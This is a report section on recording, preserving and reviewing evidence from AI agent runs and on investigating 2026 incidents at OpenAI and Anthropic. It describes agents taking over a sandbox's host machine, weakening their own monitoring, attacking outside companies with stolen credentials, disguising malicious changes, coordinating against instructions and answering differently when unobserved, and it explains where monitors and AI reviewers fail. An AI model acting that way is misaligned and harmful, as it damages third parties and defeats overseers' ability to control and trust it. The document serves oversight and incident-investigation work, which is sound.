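Recording only the traffic with the model would not have been enough. When the researchers made a harness report a failed test as passed, both to the model and in the transcript, the false result also entered the traffic record. The record of programs exposed it in all 11 runs that had a failure to hide, because it included each program's own report of whether it had succeeded. But that record did not contain the programs' full output, so a subtler falsification of a run's last result could still go unnoticed.

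Their tasks lasted no more than seven minutes, and they assumed that nothing in the run could write to the second record. A containment team can't assume that. On July 9, OpenAI's agents gained full control of the virtual machine around their sandbox and could have altered any record kept on it. In October, two of OpenAI's agents weakened the software monitoring them, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system*. Machines that run a suspected model should therefore send their records elsewhere immediately, and at least one record should come from equipment that the run has no control over.

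The gateway can supply much of the second record because it handles every approved call to an outside service. Network equipment can show connections that bypassed the gateway. Software should compare these records with the transcript during long runs and at the end of every run.

| What the comparison finds | Possible explanations | Response |
|---|---|---|
| A call in the gateway's log but not in the transcript | The harness dropped it, a reset erased it, or another program used the run's credential | Pause the run and find out what made the call |
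| A call in the transcript but not in the gateway's log | The call failed inside the sandbox, the transcript is false, or the call took another route | Search the network records for another route |
| The same call with different arguments | The harness reformatted it, or someone altered a record | Rely on the gateway's version until someone explains the difference |
| A connection in the network records only | The run has a route that nobody listed | Treat it as a critical alert |

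A mismatch doesn't always identify who acted. In another part of Zhao's case, the mail gateway shows four emails from the agent's account, while the agent's log lists three. Either the agent or a person using the same account may have sent the fourth. Giving each run its own credential removes most of this doubt.

Two records that match may still both have missed an event. The team can test for such gaps by making a few harmless connections and file changes, then checking that each appears in every record that should include it. The test only covers the kinds of event that someone thought to try.

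### Custody and clocks

The log keeper's system should let the gateway, the monitors and the network equipment add entries but not change or delete old ones. Dai and colleagues used a separate database account for each part of their second record and confined each run so that its only way out was through the recording software. No outside connection succeeded in any of the 84 runs.

A log is harder to trust if it is copied only after agents could have altered it. METR studied a copy of the agents' message board made on July 20, a day after agents gained administrator rights over the machines hosting it. METR thinks agents are unlikely to have changed the messages in any important way, but it could not rule this out. If OpenAI had copied each message to another system as it appeared, investigators could have compared the two versions.

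Independent custody is especially difficult when a developer tests its own model. Dai and colleagues checked their second record against the model supplier's copies of 708 model calls, and every copy matched. When OpenAI or Anthropic tests its own model, the same company supplies the model, runs the test and investigates afterwards. An outside evaluator or a government institute should therefore hold the log checkpoints. It would receive only hashes and entry counts, so the developer could not reasonably refuse on grounds of confidentiality.

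Clock accuracy matters when the order of events decides whether someone broke a rule. In Zhao's case, a person approves an email at 10:02:11 and the gateway delivers it at 10:02:15. If the gateway's clock were five seconds slow, the email would appear to have left before the approval.

All the recording systems should use UTC and synchronise with a time source that the runs cannot influence. Each entry should give the time of the event and the time the log received it, because a large gap may reveal a delay or a wrong clock. Reviewers should put little trust in the sandbox's own clock, since an agent may be able to change it. Request numbers are a better check on the order of events. If the gateway can act only on an existing permit, the permit's number links the action to the earlier approval even if the clocks disagree.

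### Retention, privacy and stored credentials

OpenAI's list of key events begins on April 20, when agents first wrote a file to the package server. The alert that led to its main investigation came 90 days later, on July 19. A company that deleted its logs after 90 days would have begun losing the earliest evidence on the day the investigation started. Anthropic's January incident came to light only in September, so keeping logs for six months would not have been long enough either.

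A reasonable starting point is to keep transcripts for at least a year, and decisions, alerts and hashes for as long as anyone holds a copy of the model. These periods are illustrative. When someone opens an incident, the log keeper should suspend deletion for every run that shared a model, a service or a credential with the suspicious run.

A second record also needs storage. The one Dai and colleagues built had to hold 1.08 times as much data as the transcripts it checked. In practice it took up 2.78 times as much, because two of the harnesses rewrote their whole transcript at every step and the researchers kept each version.

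Keeping a complete log also creates risks. A transcript contains whatever the model read during the run, which in Anthropic's incidents included rows from a real company's database. Reasoning text may also describe working attacks or reveal how a developer trains its models. OpenAI gave METR's investigators unredacted transcripts but, citing its intellectual property, let them publish only thirty excerpts of raw reasoning.

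The team can keep reasoning text and tool results in a separate encrypted store and put only their hashes in the audit log. Most reviewers can then work from the log, and anyone who needs the full text can request it. The store records each time someone opens the text. When a transcript's retention period ends, the team can delete it without breaking the log's hash chain, because the log still holds the transcript's hash. Short or predictable text needs a random value added before hashing, because otherwise someone could guess the text and confirm the guess by calculating the hash. The team deletes the random value along with the text.

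Logged live credentials are more dangerous than logged reasoning text, because they would be as useful to the next run that reached the archive as the keys left on OpenAI's package server were to later agents. The logging software should replace each credential it recognises with a code calculated using a secret key. A reviewer can then see when two runs used the same credential without being able to use it themselves.

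Removing credentials from the record too early can hinder an investigation. Preserved credentials, for example, helped OpenAI link its case to Hugging Face's. Staff should keep the originals sealed until they have notified the owner and the owner has cancelled the credentials, then destroy them. Redaction software will miss some credentials, particularly if an agent has encoded them, so the redacted transcripts need the same protection as stored passwords.

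## Reviewing the record after a run or an incident

Anthropic had evidence of four incidents on file but hadn't searched it thoroughly, so the incidents went unnoticed for weeks or months. Its staff found the first three on July 24, 2026, the day after they started looking. The earliest of these dated from April and had gone unnoticed for roughly 12 to 16 weeks. The company's July account doesn't date the other two. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports a fourth incident, from January, that wasn't found until August, at least six months later.

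### The review in order

A review starts with a written question, which determines the records the reviewer needs. The reviewer can use the gateway's log and the network records to answer "Did any run gain access without a named person's approval?" A question such as "Why did the model attack another company?" also requires the model's reasoning, a saved copy of the model and probably some experiments. The reviewer writes down which runs and dates the review covers and who may widen it. Someone must be able to widen it because trouble often begins before the first alert. OpenAI's agents were already leaving one another messages about six weeks before the period that OpenAI later opened to outside investigators.

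The log keeper suspends deletion of the logs and gives the reviewer working copies. The reviewer notes who selected the records and how, because records chosen for signs of an attack can't be used to estimate how often the AI system behaved well.

Reviewers then build a timeline, with a source for every entry. Records from the gateway, the network equipment and any outside victim carry more weight than the transcript, and a model's explanation of its own conduct carries the least. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that Hugging Face counted roughly 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days in its forensic analysis. That record can serve as a check on OpenAI's because OpenAI did not compile it. If two sources disagree, reviewers keep both versions in the timeline until someone explains the difference.

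For each entry, the reviewer asks which gate or escalation criterion should have been triggered, given the information available to staff or software at the time. Judging people by facts that emerged later leads to rules that nobody could have followed. If a control was not triggered when it should have been, what to change depends on why.

| Why the control did not work | Example | What to change |
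|---|---|---|
| No rule or test covered the case | Anthropic had never tested a cyber exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no permitted solution | Write the rule or add the test |
| The control did not cover this run | OpenAI's chain-of-thought monitors did not watch the July evaluations | Compare the monitored work with all running work |
| A person saw the alert and let the run continue | OpenAI's responders on June 27 | Decide who may accept that risk, and on what evidence |
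| The automatic stop failed | OpenAI's training run on September 20 | Test the stop, and page someone when it fails |

A failed control explains how a run got so far, but not why the model attempted the action. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* argues that a bad action alone does not show that a model is misaligned, because the model may have had a benign reason for it. The reason affects which remedy will work, since a simple text filter might stop a confused model, but a model that is deliberately subverting its controls will get around it. If the reviewer can't tell whether the subversion was deliberate, the team should use a remedy that works against deliberate subversion until someone can.

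The review ends with a changed rule, a named owner and a date. Staff replay the incident to see whether the new rule would have been triggered, then replay ordinary runs to count its false alarms. Near misses deserve the same treatment. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that aviation, healthcare and industry collect reports of near misses as well as accidents, and use them to study single cases and find patterns across many.

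### Random samples and targeted searches

In July, Anthropic searched 141,006 evaluation runs in which Claude could have reached the internet and found three incidents across six runs, or about one run in 23,500. Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on the day the search began and notified Irregular and the affected organisations on July 27.

A routine spot check would almost certainly have missed all six bad runs. If a reviewer reads 1,000 of the 141,006 runs at random, the chance of missing a particular bad run is 1 − 1,000/141,006, or 99.29%. The chance of missing all six is 0.9929⁶, or about 95.8%, which leaves a 4.2% chance of reading at least one. Finding all three incidents is much less likely, because two of them appeared in only one run each.

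| Runs read at random | Chance of reading at least one of the six | Chance of finding all three incidents |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4.2% | Almost none |
| 15,400 | 50% | 0.4% |
| 55,400 | 95% | 13% |
| 70,503 (half) | 98% | 23% |

A clean sample is also weak reassurance. If the reviewer found nothing in 1,000 random runs, there could still be as many as about 420 bad runs at the 95% confidence level.

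Spot checks work for common faults. A fault in 1% of runs has a better than 99.9% chance of appearing in a sample of 1,000. Spot checks work better if the reviewer samples environments instead of runs, because an open connection is a fault in the environment and every run there shares it. If the 141,006 runs had used 500 configurations (an invented figure), the reviewer could check the network records of one run from each. Those 500 checks would find any configuration whose sampled run had made an outside connection. They would miss open connections that the sampled run never tried, so they can't replace the boundary check before the first run.

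Once staff know what to look for, they should search everything. After finding the January incident, Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from evaluations unrelated to cybersecurity. Software first scanned for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and passed 9.2 million transcripts, about 2%, to Claude for review. People would have needed more than 150,000 hours to review those at a minute each. Anthropic reports that the search found the four known incidents again and nothing else of similar or worse severity.

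Finding all four known cases is only modest evidence that the search is reliable. A search that missed half of all such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time, and the people who designed this search already knew what the four looked like. A search for internet addresses also provides little evidence about misconduct that stays inside a company's own network.

The January incident came to light after staff gathering material for METR noticed that the July search, which had relied on AI agents, had missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. A team could look for such gaps by listing its runs from a second source, such as the job scheduler, and confirming that the search covered every one. Outside evaluators need to search their own records as well. METR (2026) reports that an initial scan of its evaluations found no evidence of agents hacking third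 parties, and promises a more detailed account.

### Six days inside OpenAI

The most closely documented outside review of 2026 took place at OpenAI after the attack on Hugging Face. Two METR researchers and Redwood Research's chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, carried it out. They reached an agreement with the company on July 29 and planned to spend two days there. OpenAI invited them back twice in August, for six days in total.

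OpenAI set the period under review, June 26 to July 13, and the agreement listed seven questions. These covered the models involved, their instructions, their actions and reasoning, any concealment, any collaboration and, at OpenAI's request, whether the benchmark had contributed. The agreement left out how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse, and OpenAI's safeguards and response.

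On their first two visits, the investigators relied on about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of intrusion. For the third, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, selected by searching for agents that had used the message board. Some transcripts were in both sets, so the investigators had about 1,300 in all, many of them millions of tokens long. They also received 1.2 million entries from the board, which they pieced together into more than 70,000 messages and files, and they spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They could not run the model behind about 95% of the participating agents, which OpenAI said was also unavailable to its own researchers.

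To check how complete the transcripts were, METR drew 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the action that had written each one. From this sample, it estimates that the agents in its set produced well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board, and that the transcripts captured a bit over 90% of it. Any reviewer with two records of the same events can do the same check by drawing a sample from one and looking for it in the other.

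The extra visits changed the findings. Until the third visit, the investigators thought a name that appeared throughout the messages referred to a phase of a project. It was actually the name of an agent, usually one that had organised much of the others' work. A report written after the planned two days would probably have misunderstood that agent's role.

Critics object mainly to OpenAI's control over the terms of the inquiry. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* reports that the company dictated the terms and limited the inquiry to the week of the attack, although the agents had been active for two months. OpenAI could also redact anything non-public. Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI, quoted in Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'*, object that the only people known to have examined the incident did so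 with OpenAI's consent. Investigators who need a company's consent have a reason to keep its goodwill so that they can investigate again.

METR concedes that its investigators knew their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected judgement calls during drafting and redaction. It stands by its substantive conclusions. METR took no payment, but it accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's model for the analysis. A statement at the top of the report says that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where the text notes otherwise.

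This reply is fairly persuasive about what the agents did in July, because the investigators had unredacted transcripts and could check them against the message board. It does not apply to whether OpenAI responded well or has fixed the cause, which the investigators had agreed not to examine. The report's omission of those points does not imply approval.

### Checking an AI system used as a reviewer

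Three people could not read that much material in six days, so they gave most of it to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that ran about 5% of the agents in the incident. The analysis agents wrote well over a thousand pages. METR reports that they made errors the investigators did not catch for some time, often failed to highlight the most important findings, and tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about. METR's chief scientist, Hjalmar Wijk, told The Indian Express that the AI analysis was above all "very credulous".

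In one transcript, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face project and gave it a harmless-looking description. An analysis agent reviewed the transcript, but its summary did not make clear that the agent had acted maliciously and deceptively. A second analysis agent, another copy of the same model, made the review worse by suggesting that the first might have overstated the problem, because other agents on the message board had approved the change.

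METR found no case of an analysis agent lying, but it is not confident that it would have noticed one. Reading about agents that worked together against instructions might also have prompted the analysis agents to do the same. An AI that reviews such records should therefore be contained too, at Level 0, with read-only copies of the records and no way to contact other runs, and people can then check its work.

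**Hand-read samples.** A person reads some transcripts, including some that the AI did not flag, before seeing the AI's summary. This exposes summaries that leave out or excuse misconduct, but it is a poor way to find rare cases the AI missed. A person who reads 300 of 100,000 unflagged transcripts and finds nothing wrong can conclude, at 95% confidence, only that fewer than about 1,000 of the 100,000 are bad.

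The log keeper plants altered transcripts in the AI reviewer's working copies, keeps a sealed list of them and leaves the original log untouched. If the reviewer finds 45 of 50 planted cases, it probably catches about 90% of similar misconduct, so finding 9 genuine cases would suggest there are about 10 in total. This estimate holds only if the planted cases are as hard to spot as the real ones. Some planted cases should include a confident argument that the environment is simulated, or an approval from another agent, because content like this has misled AI reviewers.

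**A second model from another developer.** Two reviewers that work separately also allow an estimate of what both have missed. If the first finds *a* cases, the second finds *b* and they have *m* in common, the likely total is:

total ≈ a × b / m

Suppose two models search the same transcripts. The first finds 8 cases, the second finds 6, and 4 appear on both lists. The estimated total is 8 × 6 / 4 = 12. The two lists contain 10 different cases, so about 2 remain undiscovered. The formula assumes that the models' errors are independent. If the second model came from the same family and found 7 cases, all of them among the first model's 8, the estimate would be 8 × 7 / 7 = 8. The search would look complete even if both models had missed the same 4 cases. A model from another developer is less likely to miss the same cases as the first, but it still might. Using one also means sending confidential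 transcripts to a competitor's service, unless the team can run the model on its own machines.

The reviewer's input matters as well as its origin. One of Anthropic's after-the-fact monitors flagged about 1% of the model's actions in the Mythos 5 transcript. When researchers removed the model's reasoning and left only the instructions, tool calls and results, the monitor flagged about 50%. But on the transcript of Anthropic's internal research model, it raised flags only because that model had acknowledged the harm in its reasoning. A team should therefore review every transcript once with the reasoning and once without, and have a person examine any large difference.

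Showing the evidence in small pieces may also help. Anthropic gave fresh copies of Mythos 5 each tool result from the incident without the preceding context. The copies were much more likely than the original run to see signs of a real system.

### What an investigation should answer

A week after OpenAI disclosed the attack, METR published a proposal for how independent researchers could investigate such incidents. The Decoder reports that METR had already documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, some by escaping sandboxes, fabricating results or hiding what they had done. METR wants developers to log these incidents systematically and investigate the worst ones in depth, with independent researchers leading or at least reviewing the work.

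The first part of an investigation would establish what happened: which models took part, under what conditions and safeguards, how their reasoning developed, whether they deceived anyone or worked together, and whether they would have gone further in other circumstances. The second part would look for the cause by checking whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour, whether it had appeared suddenly, and whether the planned remedy would address that cause.

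The second part requires much more access. Investigators would need to run the models involved, see full transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar conduct. Ideally, they could also retrain a model without part of that data to see what changed. This could take months, so METR suggests starting with a narrower inquiry and publishing the basic facts first. In its work at OpenAI, METR answered most of the first part but almost none of the second.

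A reviewer looking for causes needs the records of how people chose the model as well as the records of what it did. When Anthropic investigated itself, it identified a likely contributor that no transcript would have revealed. The company had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with early exercises that rewarded the model for accepting a legitimate obstacle and one without them. The version without the exercises scored slightly worse on alignment tests, but staff found it much more usable, and Anthropic released it. The company is now reasonably confident that removing the exercises was a mistake and that this probably contributed to the model's misconduct, though it found no single cause.

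Experiments can test a suspected cause. In a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack, none of eight ordinary Claude models attacked the simulated company, but a version Anthropic had trained to cheat attacked it in 38% of runs. This supports the idea that rewarding cheating in training can lead to such attacks, but it does not establish what happened in OpenAI's training.

Interviewing the model is less reliable. Mythos 5 gave inconsistent answers about its conduct and was more likely to acknowledge possible harm when researchers told it that no outside observer would see the reply. Anthropic has given METR eight weeks, with an option to extend, to investigate the four incidents. METR may read transcripts from before or after the incidents, and employees may share confidential information. These terms remove two of the main restrictions on the work at OpenAI.

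### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work within the companies instead of calling them in after an incident. On October 15, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company equipment, office space and nearly the same access as its own risk-assessment staff. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes three tiers of access. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish, while those in the upper two can publish without approval and publicly challenge any redaction.

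Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under older terms that let Anthropic veto publication, though Anthropic removed nothing. OpenAI's November agreements are harder to compare because each of the four assessors has different terms. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, describes some of those terms in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

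| Engagement | Access | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI, July and August | Selected transcripts, the message board and some staff, for six days | No access to the main model; OpenAI could redact |
| METR's review of Anthropic's risk report, October | The internal version of the report | Anthropic could redact or veto publication |
| METR inside Anthropic, from October | Roughly that of a risk-assessment employee | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture; narrow redactions |
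| Apollo Research inside OpenAI, announced in November | Four months of work within the company | OpenAI selects the staff and may withhold information for technical, security or commercial reasons |
| Transluce at OpenAI, announced in November | Models, safety documents and researchers | OpenAI approves each in advance |

Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic compares its arrangement with independent evaluators to regulators placing examiners inside large banks, while admitting that the parallel is imperfect. The weak point is that AI companies select their evaluators and negotiate what they may see, whereas a bank cannot choose its regulator.

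Financial ties between evaluators and the companies they assess are a further complication. Anthropic's first named embedded evaluator was the consulting firm Accenture, whose work it will pay for directly. The two companies already run a joint business group. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that a group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

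Companies do have a reason to keep some control, because an evaluator who also works with competitors could leak highly valuable details to them. METR's terms at Anthropic address this by defining in advance which categories of information are secret and letting the evaluator object in public. A containment team that brings in an outside reviewer could easily adopt both terms. It should also let the reviewer choose whom to interview, since management may not select the staff who doubted a decision.

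### Reporting an incident outside the company

Voluntary access does not settle what a company must disclose against its wishes. California, New York and the EU have each passed laws that require developers to report certain serious AI incidents. The definitions and deadlines differ, and a model's escape from an internal test does not automatically meet every definition. Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat who is co-sponsoring a federal bill on frontier AI, told The Indian Express that reporting incidents like OpenAI's is still voluntary. That description is too broad if it includes state and foreign law.

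A team should therefore have its lawyers read the current text of each law before the first run and write down whether it covers unreleased models and internal testing, how much harm an incident must cause, what starts the reporting deadline, and which authority receives the report. The starting point matters when an incident is discovered late. Anthropic found its January incident in August, long after a deadline counted from the incident, rather than from its discovery, would have expired.

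Arnold and Llerena worry that legal requirements to report incidents are not enough. Common Dreams reports that they want a federal body modelled on the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates aircraft accidents. The body could compel documents and testimony, examine the systems involved and hire outside experts such as METR. It would investigate only when clear triggers were met, and would limit each investigation to the incident itself. The law would protect some confidential information.

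Whatever the law requires, people whose systems the model entered during a run need to know quickly so they can cancel credentials and look for damage. Anthropic sent its notices three days after finding its first incidents. The first notice should give times, addresses, the credentials involved and any known changes to the victim's systems. It should leave out claims about what the model believed. Anthropic made such claims in July and withdrew them in September.
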